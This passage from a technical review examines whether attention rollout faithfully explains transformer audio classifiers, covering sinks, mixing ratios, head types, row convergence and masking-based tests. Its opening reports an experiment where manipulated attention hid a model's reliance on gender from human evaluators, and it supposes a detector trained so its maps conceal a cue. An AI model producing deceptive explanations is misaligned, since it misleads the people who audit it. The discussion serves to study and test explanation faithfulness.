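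The manipulated attention weights misled three graduate students, who looked at highlighted biographies with predictions from LSTM models that relied on gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention, but 0% when they saw the manipulated attention. They still rated the manipulated highlighting 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the original.

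High accuracy and a sensible map together can't rule out deceptive attention, although none of this shows that ordinary training produces it. In a dispute over a recording, a company that supplied both the detector and its attention maps could have trained the detector so that the maps never highlight silence. An opposing expert would need access to the detector to test this.

### From one attention layer to a transformer

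*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical study of the question, points out that Jain and Wallace and their critics relied mainly on experiments. Their conclusions therefore depend on the networks they tested. Apart from BERT, these were mostly recurrent networks with a single attention layer after the encoder. Serrano and Smith noted that self-attention could behave differently.

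The problem of mixed vectors carries over to transformers most directly, because an LSTM encoder mixes the words once, while a transformer mixes them again in every layer. Rollout is meant to solve this problem, which would explain why raw attention matched occlusion well in the first layer of Abnar and Zuidema's verb model but not in the last. AST's patches also enter the first layer unmixed, apart from their overlap, whereas wav2vec 2.0's tokens are already mixed when they enter.

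The finding that shuffling the weights has little effect probably carries over less well to transformers. An LSTM has already carried information along the text, so its attention layer only has to summarise the result. In a transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, so shuffling the weights in all 12 layers would probably ruin the classifier. That result would show that the attention pattern matters as a whole, but not that a token with a weight of 0.02 matters twice as much as one with 0.01.

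In either kind of network, many different attention weightings can give the same result when the input is long. Wiegreffe and Pinter find this unsurprising, since the model reduces an average IMDB review of 179 words to one number. The same should hold for the roughly 200 tokens that wav2vec 2.0 makes from a four-second recording.

### Why use attention at all?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why researchers were trying to defend attention as an explanation. Most of the papers in the debate aimed to identify which inputs mattered to a prediction, usually for someone developing the model. Gradients, occlusion and related methods address that question directly. They generally take into account the whole calculation from input to output, while an attention weight describes only one point in it. Attention is easy to extract, but computing a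 gradient takes only one line of code and little more time. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

This argument is hard to answer when the question is which sounds a detector's decision depends on. Part of the reply is that the alternatives also have problems. Occlusion, for example, can create unnatural inputs, as Bastings and Filippova acknowledge.

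*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) applied four attribution methods to pairs of speech classifiers that differed only in their random training seed. The classifiers agreed on the vast majority of recordings, but their attribution maps generally agreed poorly. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between the classifiers, since two networks can reach the same decision from different cues. Either way, an analyst can't replace rollout with a gradient method and assume that the new map is reliable.

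The best answer to Bastings and Filippova is that attention can help with a different question they also consider worth studying, which is how information moves inside the model. Suppose the CLS token of a detector attends to the final silence through one head in layer 3. A gradient map of the input might show that the silence matters, but it wouldn't identify this route. The attention weights save some searching by suggesting which head to block, but the evidence comes from blocking it and checking whether the verdict changes.

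### What recent studies have added

Recent work has largely moved in this direction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the debate from early visualisations, through the criticism of 2019 and the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, to experiments that alter individual heads. According to the paper, attention maps can suggest plausible hypotheses about a model but don't uncover the underlying mechanism. *In Transformer We Trust?* reports that people still widely use attention weights as a practical debugging tool.

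In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) applied such an intervention to a spoofed-speech detector that combines the layers of WavLM with 152 hand-designed measurements of the voice and the recording channel. The measurements form six groups, and each group attends to 13 of WavLM's layers, so the attention weights rank layers, whereas a rollout map ranks moments in the recording. Won removed one layer at a time from the attention calculation and measured the change in the equal error rate. If attention reflects importance, removing the layers with the highest weights should raise the error rate the most.

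The correlation between a layer's weight and the damage was 0.62 for replayed recordings of genuine speech and −0.28 for synthetic speech. Yet the attention weights were stable when Won recomputed them on resampled data, with a rank correlation of 0.99. A reproducible attention map can therefore still be a poor guide to what helps the detector.

With only 13 layers, −0.28 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the results come from a single trained model. The error rate is also an awkward measure of influence, because it depends on whether a component helps or harms the detector. When Won switched off the branch that uses the hand-designed measurements, the error rate rose by 0.76 percentage points for replayed speech but fell by 0.67 for synthetic speech, so this attention branch was making the detector worse on synthetic speech. A layer with a high weight could therefore strongly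 influence the verdicts in the wrong direction, and removing it would lower the error rate. Won's test would treat this as evidence against the attention weights, even though the high weight had correctly marked an influential layer. Measuring how far each recording's score moves, in either direction, would show a layer's influence whether it helps or harms the detector.

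## The assumptions rollout makes about the network

Rollout assumes that an attention weight in any layer shows how much a token contributes, and it needs several more assumptions to combine the layers. Some of these assumptions cause only small errors in ordinary networks, but others can give the highest score to a moment of audio the classifier hardly used. Most measurements of these errors come from text models, so for AST and wav2vec 2.0 they mainly suggest what an analyst should check.

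### The length of the value vectors

An attention head multiplies each value vector by its weight, so a token's contribution depends on both. Rollout uses only the attention weights. Suppose a consonant has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, while a vowel has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2. The consonant adds a vector of length 0.08, and the vowel adds one of length 0.40. In that layer, rollout assigns the consonant four times as much as the vowel, although the vowel contributes five times as much.

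Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, examined this problem in BERT, which has the same number of layers and heads as AST. They wrote a head's output for token i as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)\,W_O$$

where α is the attention weight, the bracket is the value vector, and W_O is the matrix that processes the head's output. They then took the length of α f(x) as the token's contribution.

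On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the length of f(x) was typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average. For ordinary words, this length was almost unrelated to the attention weight, with a rank correlation of −0.06. Ignoring the length therefore adds noise to the scores of ordinary words but doesn't bias them much.

The bias is much larger for the separator, a token that marks the end of each passage. Its attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so they largely cancelled out. The separator, the CLS token, commas and full stops all received very large attention weights but generally contributed little.

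BERT also gave shorter vectors to frequent words, but the attention weights on those words showed no such pattern. The nearest equivalent in speech may be silence, which is common and usually uninformative. If a speech model shortens the vectors of silent frames, rollout will overstate their influence. A detector trained on data in which silence distinguishes spoofed from genuine speech might lengthen them instead, so an analyst would have to measure the vectors.

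Accounting for vector length is still only a partial correction, because two long vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel each other, and a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on the final linear layer's output.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much attention but carries little content, such as BERT's separator. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the sink is usually the first token in language models and often a patch of plain background in image transformers.

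Sinks probably arise because the softmax forces each head's weights to sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. Training can produce a token whose key matches most queries and whose value vector is short, so the head can put its weight on that token and change almost nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues found support for this account in their measurements of the separator.

Work on language models has found both conditions. *What are you sinking?* (2025) reports earlier observations that queries point in nearly the same direction as the first token's key. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) reports that, during training, early tokens come to attract attention while their value vectors stay short. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) also found much less variance in the sink's value vector than in those of other tokens.

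Researchers disagree about whether sinks are empty. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) tested whether a small classifier could identify a text's topic from the vector at a single position. The classifier did no better than chance at the positions that received the most attention, and succeeded only at positions that received very little. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that shapes the model's output. It also describes how similar tokens in image transformers led researchers to add "registers", extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image.

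Whether the sink is empty or holds a summary of the whole recording, readers can learn little from its heat-map score about the sound at that position.

There is little evidence from audio. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) examined a language model that transcribes speech from sound and lip movements. The first token received far more attention than the others across the layers. From the third layer on, tokens with little meaning, such as the markers around the audio, also became sinks. Reducing these later sinks improved transcription when the audio and video were highly compressed.

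*AURA* leaves the first audio position out of its maps as a sink but doesn't report how much attention that position received. Both studies concern language models that take audio tokens as input. AST and wav2vec 2.0 are encoders, and their sinks, if they have any, could be at other positions. The "popular" frames that an earlier study saw in wav2vec 2.0 may be sinks, but their attention weights alone can't confirm this, because a sink must also carry little content.

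To work out what a sink would do to a time curve, we can follow the score down from the CLS token. At each layer, half of the score at every position stays there, and the other half moves to other positions in proportion to the attention weights. If every token in every layer gives a share v of its attention to the sink, the sink's score after L layers is

$$v\,(1-0.5^L)$$

With v = 0.4 and 12 layers, the sink ends up with almost exactly 0.4 of the total. In our four-second recording, the other 198 tokens would average 0.003 each, so the curve would show one spike about 130 times as high as the rest. If the spike fell in the final silence, an analyst could easily conclude that the classifier had based its verdict on the silence. But if the sink's value vector were one twentieth as long as the others, it would supply only about 3% of what the heads mix in.

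Leaving the sink out of the plot makes the scores at other frames visible again but doesn't fully correct them, because some of that score passed through the sink in a higher layer.

### How much a token keeps of itself

Rollout assumes that the attention heads and the residual connection contribute equally to a token's new vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the actual proportions in text models. They split each new vector into a part that comes from other tokens and a part that comes from the token itself, and calculated the mixing ratio

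$$r=\frac{\lVert \text{part from other tokens}\rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other tokens}\rVert+\lVert \text{part from the token itself}\rVert}$$

where the bars denote the length of a vector. The second part includes both the residual connection and the attention a token gives itself. These are the average ratios on the Wikipedia passages:

| Calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
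| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights with rollout's equal split | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, with the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, with layer normalisation as well | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The equal split therefore overstated the mixing by a factor of 2.5 to 3. The ratio also varied between tokens and layers, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base, so no single number would fit them all. It was lower in deeper models, averaging 37% in a very small version of BERT and 15% in a large one.

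The error affects how far rollout spreads the score. Over 12 layers, the equal split implies that information changes position about six times on its way to the output. A mixing ratio of 19% implies about two. With less mixing, direct attention from the CLS token counts for more relative to indirect routes.

Much of the vowel's advantage in the earlier two-layer example came from the convention. With it, the vowel scored about 1.5 times as high as the silence. If the heads contribute only 20% in each layer, the scores become 0.158 and 0.137, and the ratio falls to about 1.15.

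The equal split may be less wrong for the CLS token than for others. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT mixes relatively more context into the placeholder for a hidden word, at least in the middle and later layers. The placeholder has to get its content from other tokens, and so does AST's CLS token. This reasoning doesn't apply to a wav2vec 2.0 classifier that averages over frames, because each frame starts with its own content.

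A table for BERT doesn't give the right share for AST, but an analyst can recompute the map with the heads' share set to 0.2 and compare it with the usual version. If the order of the top-ranked moments changes, that order depends on an arbitrary number.

### Feed-forward layers and normalisation

Rollout also leaves out layer normalisation and the feed-forward networks. The table suggests that leaving out normalisation matters less than assuming an equal split. Including normalisation lowered the mixing ratio by only about 3.5 percentage points in both models, far less than replacing the equal split with measured lengths did.

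Normalisation can change each token's share of a vector. It divides all contributions to the vector by the same number, which keeps their proportions the same, but then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. If a token's contribution lies mostly in entries with large factors, its share grows.

The feed-forward networks are harder to assess, and Kobayashi and colleagues left them for future work. But these networks move no information between tokens, so rollout doesn't miss any routes between tokens by leaving them out.

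Feed-forward networks can change how much each route matters. An attention head might bring the vowel's buzz into the CLS vector, and the feed-forward network might then add a vector that cancels it, but rollout would still credit the vowel. The feed-forward network could also strengthen a faint trace of the silence until that trace determined the classification.

The non-linear step creates a more basic difficulty, because it makes each sound's share of the output ambiguous. If the vowel contributes 2 to an entry and the silence contributes −3, the sum is −1, and a function that sets negative values to zero returns 0. Alone, the vowel would have produced 2 and the silence 0. These add up to 2 instead of 0, so there is no unique way to divide the output between the two sounds. Rollout does not account for this, because it treats the whole network as a chain of averages.

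### Averaging different kinds of heads

When rollout averages the heads of a layer, it treats them as equally important. Yang, Liu and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers*, found large differences between heads. They trained three speech transformers, each with 12 layers, to reconstruct hidden stretches of a spectrogram. The models differed only in how many consecutive frames they had to reconstruct at a time. Their heads fell into three groups:

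- Diagonal heads attend to nearby frames, and the edges of their attention patterns often match the boundaries between phonemes.
- Vertical heads attend to the same few frames from every position, often those of particular phonemes.
- Global heads spread their attention widely, without a clear pattern.

The researchers switched off heads to find out which ones mattered, starting with the clearest examples of each type. Removing 24 diagonal heads significantly reduced performance on all three test tasks: reconstructing the spectrogram, classifying phonemes and recognising speakers. Vertical heads mattered mainly for recognising speakers. Global heads mattered least, and switching them off improved phoneme classification. In total, they could remove more than half of the heads without losing performance.

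Ranking the heads by their largest attention weights was a worse guide to which ones were expendable than ranking them by how evenly they spread their attention. Some heads with large weights had no recognisable function, while others with smaller weights consistently avoided certain sounds, such as silence, and were more useful for recognising speakers.

Suppose rollout averages the heads of such a model, with equal numbers of the three types in each layer and every vertical head putting its full weight on the same frame. As the score moves down through 12 layers, it will almost certainly pass through a vertical or global head. The last one it passes through largely determines where it ends up, because diagonal heads shift it by only a few frames. About half of the total score therefore lands at or near the vertical heads' frame, and the other half spreads over the recording. The diagonal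 heads do little more than blur this result, even though removing them had the largest effect.

The other two types of head probably contribute too much to the score. The diagonal heads move information only a short distance, so the map need not highlight whatever they attend to.

The balance could also differ in a classifier. Labelling a whole recording is more like recognising a speaker than classifying phonemes, so vertical heads may deserve more weight. An analyst can test this by switching off heads of each type in the detector itself.

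### Why the rows converge with depth

Multiplying many layers together causes a problem of its own. Each row of the rollout matrix is a map for one output token, and in a deep network these maps can become practically identical. We can measure how different the rows of a matrix A are with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest summed absolute difference between any two rows:

$$\tau(A)=\frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |A_{ij}-A_{kj}|$$

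It is 0 if all rows are the same and 1 if two rows have no overlap. For a product of two such matrices,

$$\tau(AB)\le\tau(A)\,\tau(B)$$

Each row of AB is a weighted average of the rows of B. Any two rows of A share at least a fraction 1 − τ(A) of their weight, and this shared part contributes equally to the two corresponding rows of AB. Only the remaining weight, at most τ(A), can make those rows differ. It averages rows of B that differ by at most τ(B), so the rows of AB differ by at most τ(A)τ(B).

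If every head attends uniformly to all n tokens, then after mixing with the identity, each row holds 0.5 + 0.5/n at its own position and 0.5/n everywhere else. Any two rows differ by 0.5 at two positions, so τ = 0.5. After 12 layers, the rows differ by at most 0.5¹², or about 0.00024.

For a wav2vec 2.0 classifier, the first frame's row, the plain average of the rows and an average weighted by gradients would then all give the same map. The last layer's CLS weights determine what the CLS token takes in just before the decision, but changing them could move at most 0.05% of the total score, because in rollout they only combine the rows of the 11 layers below.

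Real attention is not uniform. *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) shows that if W is a layer's attention matrix before mixing, the mixed matrix satisfies τ ≤ (1 + τ(W))/2. When attention is strongly local, two distant frames attend to almost entirely different tokens, and τ(W) is close to 1. If τ(W) = 0.9 in each of 12 layers, the bound for their product is 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, so the rows need not converge. The paper also shows that with many tokens, no layer's coefficient can fall much below 0.5, because the identity makes up half of each mixed matrix.

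They then measured the coefficient in transformers that estimate a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, each of which has its own token. They trained models of different depths, three for each depth:

| Layers | Uniform attention | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 0.012 |
| 11 | 0.00049 | 0.00076 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000015 |

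The rows of the trained models' rollout matrices converged almost as fast as under uniform attention. The matrices were averaged over the whole test set, so the rows for one person could differ more. The models' accuracy hardly changed with depth, so the convergence did not indicate better or worse predictions.

Rows can converge without becoming flat, since they can all concentrate their weight on the same few tokens. In the trained models, the shared row was only mildly uneven. A typical feature's score differed from the average by about 15%, compared with about 2% in untrained networks.

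Speech models may converge more slowly because of their diagonal heads. But the bound applies to the whole product, so a few layers with broad attention are enough to make the rows nearly identical. Channing and colleagues saw local attention in the early layers of their wav2vec 2.0 detector and broad attention in the later ones. If attention were nearly uniform in six of the detector's layers, the rows would differ by less than 2%, whatever the other layers did. Computing τ for the finished rollout matrix would show whether this happens for a given recording.

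Rollout's equal split between attention and the residual connection also exaggerates how much the rows of the rollout matrix converge. With uniform attention and BERT's measured mixing ratio of 19%, the rows could still differ by about 0.08 after 12 layers. So the token vectors inside the network may remain distinct even when rollout assigns them all the same sources.

Biccari and colleagues use rollout to describe how attention redistributes weight among tokens as the layers combine, not to explain a model's predictions. They also think it can be useful for comparing trained with untrained models. They argue that only experiments that intervene in the model could show whether a highly ranked feature matters to the prediction.

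### Causal masks

Rollout's bias towards early tokens in a decoder comes from the causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so any score that reaches it stays there.

The effect grows quickly with depth. If each of three tokens divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, the last token's rollout scores for the first, second and third tokens are 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67 after one layer, and about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 after 12. An analyst would conclude that the first moment of the recording almost entirely decided the classification, although attention was as even as the mask allowed.

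Part of this tilt reflects the real network, because a sound can influence later positions but not earlier ones. For decoders, Abnar and Zuidema recommend adjusting the attention weights for the number of tokens each position can attend to before applying rollout. In audio, this matters for language models that take sound as input, and perhaps for detectors built to work on live speech.

### Sign and class

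Even if the shares were correct, they would leave out part of what a classifier does with the tokens. Its final layer computes the score of class c by multiplying the CLS vector by learned weights w_c. If we accept rollout's picture of that vector as a mixture of the input tokens x_j with shares R_j, the score is

$$s_c=\sum_j R_j\,(w_c\cdot x_j)$$

apart from a constant. Rollout reports R_j and drops the bracket. But only the bracket depends on the class, and only the bracket can be negative.

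If a street recording contains a siren and a barking dog, AST can assign both labels, but rollout produces a single map for both. If that map highlights the siren, it gives the wrong explanation for the dog label.

The problem is milder for a detector with two classes, because evidence for a spoof is also evidence against bona fide speech, so the same moments matter to both scores. But the map still doesn't show which class each moment supports. A natural breath that almost led the detector to classify the speech as bona fide would look the same as a badly joined syllable.

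Two of Abnar and Zuidema's example sentences show how much this matters. The model misclassified one of them, and rollout gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the subject of the verb. Making that noun singular reversed the prediction, so the highly scored word had influenced it. The model correctly classified the other sentence, described earlier, in which both "article" and "systems" scored highly. Making its subject plural reversed the prediction. A reader couldn't tell from the scores alone which of the two nouns had supported the correct answer.

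Shapley values can show whether part of the input raises or lowers the score for a particular class if the payoff is the model's output. The Shapley values that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky derived for attention flow can't show this, because their payoff is total flow, which is never negative and is the same for every class.

Biccari and colleagues compared rollout with Shapley values for the output itself. For any group of features, their payoff is the average prediction when those features keep their actual values and random values from reference data replace the rest. They analysed a simplified model in which the rollout matrix R is the same for every input:

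$$f(x)=\beta^{T}Rx+e(x)$$

Here β holds fixed weights, and e(x) is whatever the linear part misses. If the features are independent and average zero, the importance I_j of feature j, meaning the average size of its Shapley value, satisfies

$$I_j\le \beta^{+}s_j\,\mathbb{E}|x_j|+2\lVert e\rVert_\infty$$

where s_j is the sum of column j of R, β⁺ is the largest absolute weight in β, and the last term is twice the largest error. When the error is small, a feature with a very low rollout score can't matter much. A high score guarantees nothing, because the feature's positive and negative effects may cancel.

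Biccari and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't claim it validates rollout. Real attention changes with the input, and neighbouring frames of speech are far from independent. In their age models, rollout and an approximation of Shapley values shared 50% to 78% of their six top-ranked features on average, depending on depth, but across all 72 features the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. The bound could hardly have separated most of these features, because their rollout scores typically differed from the average by only about 15%.

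## How rollout maps are tested, and what the tests show

To test whether a trained classifier's rollout maps are faithful, an analyst has to alter the recording and run the classifier again. Abnar and Zuidema ran this kind of test on text by blanking out one word at a time. Most later tests mask more and more of the input, in the order the map ranks its parts.

### Deletion and insertion

For a detector of synthetic speech, a deletion test has four steps:

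1. Cut the recording into segments, for example 40 segments of 100 milliseconds, and add up the rollout scores of the tokens in each one.
2. Mask the segment with the highest total, run the detector on the altered recording and note the spoof score.
3. Mask the next segment as well, run the detector again, and continue until nothing of the original is left.
4. Plot the spoof score against the masked fraction and compute the area under the curve.

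If p(f) is the score after masking the top-ranked fraction f of the recording, the result is

$$\text{Deletion}=\int_0^1 p(f)\,df$$

When the map puts the sounds that the decision depends on at the top, the score falls early and the area is small.

Suppose we use four segments, and the spoof score goes from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and finally 0.10. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.29. If masking in random order lowers the score evenly, from 0.90 to 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, the area is 0.50, so the map did better than chance. The 0.29 means little without this comparison, because a detector that gave the intact recording only 0.55 would produce a fairly small area whatever order the segments were masked in.

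An insertion test starts from the fully masked recording and restores the segments, beginning with the highest-ranked. Here a larger area under the score curve is better, because with a good map the score recovers after only a few segments are restored.

Some papers use the terms positive and negative perturbation. Positive perturbation masks from the top of the ranking, like deletion. Negative perturbation masks from the bottom, so with a good map the score should stay high for as long as possible. If negative perturbation and insertion use the same kind of masking, one is the other run backwards, because masking the lowest-ranked 70% gives the same recording as restoring the top 30%. The areas under the two score curves are then equal, so reporting both adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

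These tests put rollout at a disadvantage because its scores are unsigned, so they don't show whether a sound raises or lowers the detector's output. For example, a map might rank a natural breath first, and masking that breath might raise the spoof score from 0.80 to 0.95. The breath influenced the detector, but the rise in the score makes the deletion result worse. Measuring the size of the change in either direction would avoid this problem, as with Won's layer removals.

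Another check replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain anything the model learned in training. Rollout fails part of this check by construction. Randomising the final linear layer, or the value matrices and feed-forward network of the last transformer layer, makes the detector's outputs meaningless but leaves the rollout map exactly the same, because none of these parameters affects the attention weights. Randomising the queries and keys would normally change the map. A map that passed the whole check could still be unfaithful, because passing shows only that the map depends on training somehow.

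### When two sounds carry the same evidence

Suppose a detector gives our four-second recording a spoof score of 0.95 when both the buzzing vowel and the suspicious final silence are present, 0.95 when only one of them is present, and 0.10 when both are masked. Masking one segment at a time would then give each an importance of zero, although together they account for the high score.

Shapley values handle this case better. The first cue added raises the score by 0.85, and the second adds nothing. Each cue comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of (0.85 + 0)/2 = 0.425.

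A deletion test masks segments cumulatively, so it eventually removes both cues. But the score doesn't fall until the lower-ranked cue is gone, whereas in an insertion test it rises as soon as the higher-ranked cue is back. If the recording has ten segments and each cue fills one of them, the results are:

| Ranks of the two cues | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
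| 1 and 2 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Random order, on average | 0.68 | 0.68 |

A map that ranks the vowel first and the silence last gets the best possible insertion result and a deletion result worse than chance. Both results are correct, because the vowel is sufficient for the verdict but not necessary. An analyst who ran only one of the tests would learn only one of these facts. A list of scores can't show that the vowel and the silence are each enough on their own, so even a map that ranks both at the top could lead a reader to expect that cleaning up the vowel would change the verdict.

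Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) ran into the same difficulty with images in *ATMAN*. Their method, AtMan, reduces the attention a token receives in every layer and measures how the output changes. They note that suppressing single tokens often fails when the input is redundant, as when an object fills several patches. They therefore suppress each token together with all tokens whose vectors closely resemble it.

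For sound, an analyst could mask all the vowels that share the same buzz together. That wouldn't help with a vowel and a silence, because they don't resemble each other. The analyst would have to mask pairs of segments, and 40 segments form 780 pairs.

### What the mask puts in place of the sound

Masking sound in a classifier's input means replacing it with something else, even if only silence. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured how classifiers respond to the replacement, known as the fill. They tested AST and two versions of PANNs, a convolutional network, on 1,100 clips from 22 sound classes. Their three fills were zeros, the clip's own average spectrum, and random noise with roughly that spectrum.

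When they masked whole clips, AST still recognised sounds in them:

| Fill | AST's most common top class | Clips | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Silence | 1,100 | 0.61 |
| Average spectrum | Mains hum | 857 | 0.69 |
| Noise | White noise | 969 | 0.47 |

So all of these fills carry information. For example, in a deletion test for the class "Mains hum", masking with the average spectrum would often add evidence for that class.

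The researchers then masked random parts of each clip and studied all 527 class scores together. They converted each confidence q into a logit, ln(q/(1 − q)), and drew a straight line from the output for the fully masked clip to the output for the original. Let **d** be the vector along this line, and let Δ**v** be the change from the fully masked output to a partly masked one. They split this change into a part along the line and a perpendicular part:

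$$\tau=\frac{\Delta\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2},\qquad d_\perp=\lVert\Delta\mathbf{v}-\tau\,\mathbf{d}\rVert$$

Suppose there are only two classes, dog and mains hum. The original clip's dog logit is 4 higher than the fully masked clip's, and its hum logit is the same, so **d** = (4, 0). Compared with the fully masked clip, a half-masked clip raises the dog logit by 2 and the hum logit by 3. Then τ = 0.5, which looks like a smooth transition halfway to the original. A test that tracks only the dog logit would miss the rise in the hum logit, but the perpendicular part of the change captures it. That part has a length of 3, and the whole change has a length of about 3.6, a ratio of 0.83.

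On the real clips, the average ratio was between 0.41 and 0.53 for AST, depending on the fill, and between 0.67 and 0.77 for PANNs. The fill may not account for all of this. If a clip contains a dog and a siren, masking the dog moves the output away from the line because the siren remains. The results for fully masked clips are clearer evidence of a fill effect, because those clips keep none of the original's timing.

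In AST with the noise fill, restoring a random 2.5% of the spectrogram moved the correct class's logit about halfway to its original value. With more than 75% restored, the logit was on average higher than for the intact clip. An insertion curve could therefore climb steeply at the start whichever segments were restored first, and later rise above the intact clip's value. This is another reason to compare every curve with one from a random order.

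Training can make a fill less unusual for a model. The two PANNs versions differed only in whether training had included SpecAugment, which sets random strips of the spectrogram to zero. With SpecAugment, the perpendicular changes under zero fill varied about half as much within a clip, but the results for the other two fills hardly changed. García-Peguinho and colleagues used an AST model trained with SpecAugment, so zeros may be a reasonable fill for it. However, zeros also represent silence, which can be a cue for a synthetic speech detector.

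If a detector treats silence as a sign of genuine speech, filling segments with zeros lowers the spoof score regardless of which segments the map ranks first. Zeroing segments in random order adds the same total amount of silence, so comparing the map against it removes much of the problem. But rollout tends to highlight neighbouring tokens, which creates a few long gaps, while random order creates many short ones. A better control is to shift the same map along the recording, moving whatever runs off the end to the beginning. The gaps then keep nearly the same lengths but fall on different sounds.

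Retraining the model on masked data also makes masks familiar to it, but takes more computation. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, did this for a network that detects faults from machine noise. They set one frequency band at a time to zero, retrained and retested the network, and measured how much its predictions changed. They then correlated these changes with the importance four attribution methods had assigned to each band. Occlusion matched the changes best, and the gradient-based methods often missed the bands that mattered.

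However, retraining tests a new network, which can learn to use other bands that carry the same information. The change will then be small even if the original network depended heavily on the missing band. Forensic analysts need to know about the network that produced the verdict, so testing that network with several fills is more useful to them than testing a new one with a single fill.

### Comparing maps with annotated events

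Some researchers avoid masking in the evaluation by comparing maps with annotations of where a sound occurs. Heritage and colleagues' comparison of rollout with listeners' marks belongs to this group. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, built a benchmark from tasks in which the relevant moments are known:

- A classifier based on wav2vec 2.0 detects the word "little" in recorded speech, with 82% accuracy.
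- AST detects speech, music and dogs in AudioSet clips whose sounds people have marked in time.
- A third model counts the kick-drum hits in sequences of ten drum sounds, with 97% accuracy.

The researchers tested explanation methods that need no access to the classifier's internals. They cut each recording into 100-millisecond segments, made 3,000 versions with random groups of segments masked, and ran the classifier on each version. They then fitted a simpler model to predict the classifier's score from the list of masked segments. This model was a linear regression, a version of Kernel SHAP (which approximates Shapley values), or a random forest (a set of decision trees). The importance scores are the simpler model's weights, or their equivalent in a random forest.

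Like Heritage and colleagues, they measured agreement by AUC, but they compared segments inside the event with segments outside it. The random forest did best on every task, which suggests that segments often matter in combination rather than independently. For the word "little", every method scored close to 1.0. Noise was the better fill for the drums, while zeros were better for all three AudioSet sounds. Since AST classified all three of those sounds, the best fill may depend on the model.

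Agreement was lower for drums, mainly because the annotations include the nearly silent tail of each hit, while most of the energy is at the start. When the researchers counted only the first quarter of a second of each hit, the best method also came close to 1.0, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human labels applies here too, because agreement with event labels measures faithfulness only if the model uses the event. A dog detector might respond instead to traffic noise, because people often record dogs in the street. Bolaños and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing tasks that are hard to solve without the event and by explaining only correct detections. They also obtained their scores by masking, and explanations made that way could hardly have reached an AUC of nearly 1.0 if the classifier had been ignoring the word. Rollout doesn't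 involve masking, so the same AUC for a rollout map would not show that the classifier uses the word.

Bolaños and colleagues also planted a false cue by adding coughs to the recordings labelled "happy" in a collection of emotional speech, then trained a classifier on the result. Its AUC for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so it had evidently learned to use the coughs. The random forest method with zero fill located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. This is the most convincing part of the benchmark, because the researchers know what the model relies on. They did not include rollout, but the same design would suit it well. Researchers could add a click to every spoof in the training data, confirm that the detector depends on it, and see whether rollout ranks the click first.

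A deletion-style measure, based on how far the score fell after masking the top segments, ranked the methods quite differently from the annotations. For drums, Kernel SHAP was the best method by this measure but the worst by agreement with the annotations. The researchers regard this as a weakness of deletion tests. They cite work showing that such tests can give high scores to suppressor variables, features that carry no information about the class but help the model cancel noise. For example, a detector might use a stretch of background hum to subtract the same hum from the speech.

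Whether that is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Someone studying what distinguishes spoofed speech would not want the hum highlighted. But the detector's output does depend on the hum, so a faithful map should include it, and for a forensic analyst's purposes such a map should score well on the deletion test.

### Tests of plain rollout on text and images

The AtMan paper includes one of the least favourable results for rollout. Deiseroth and colleagues adapted rollout to generative decoder models by adding the expected answer to the prompt and reading the attention from the answer's tokens. They then measured precision, the share of a map's total score that falls on the annotated object or passage:

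| Method | OpenImages (pictures) | SQuAD (questions about a text) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 43.6% | 23.1% |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 58.3% | 72.7% |
| AtMan | 65.5% | 73.7% |

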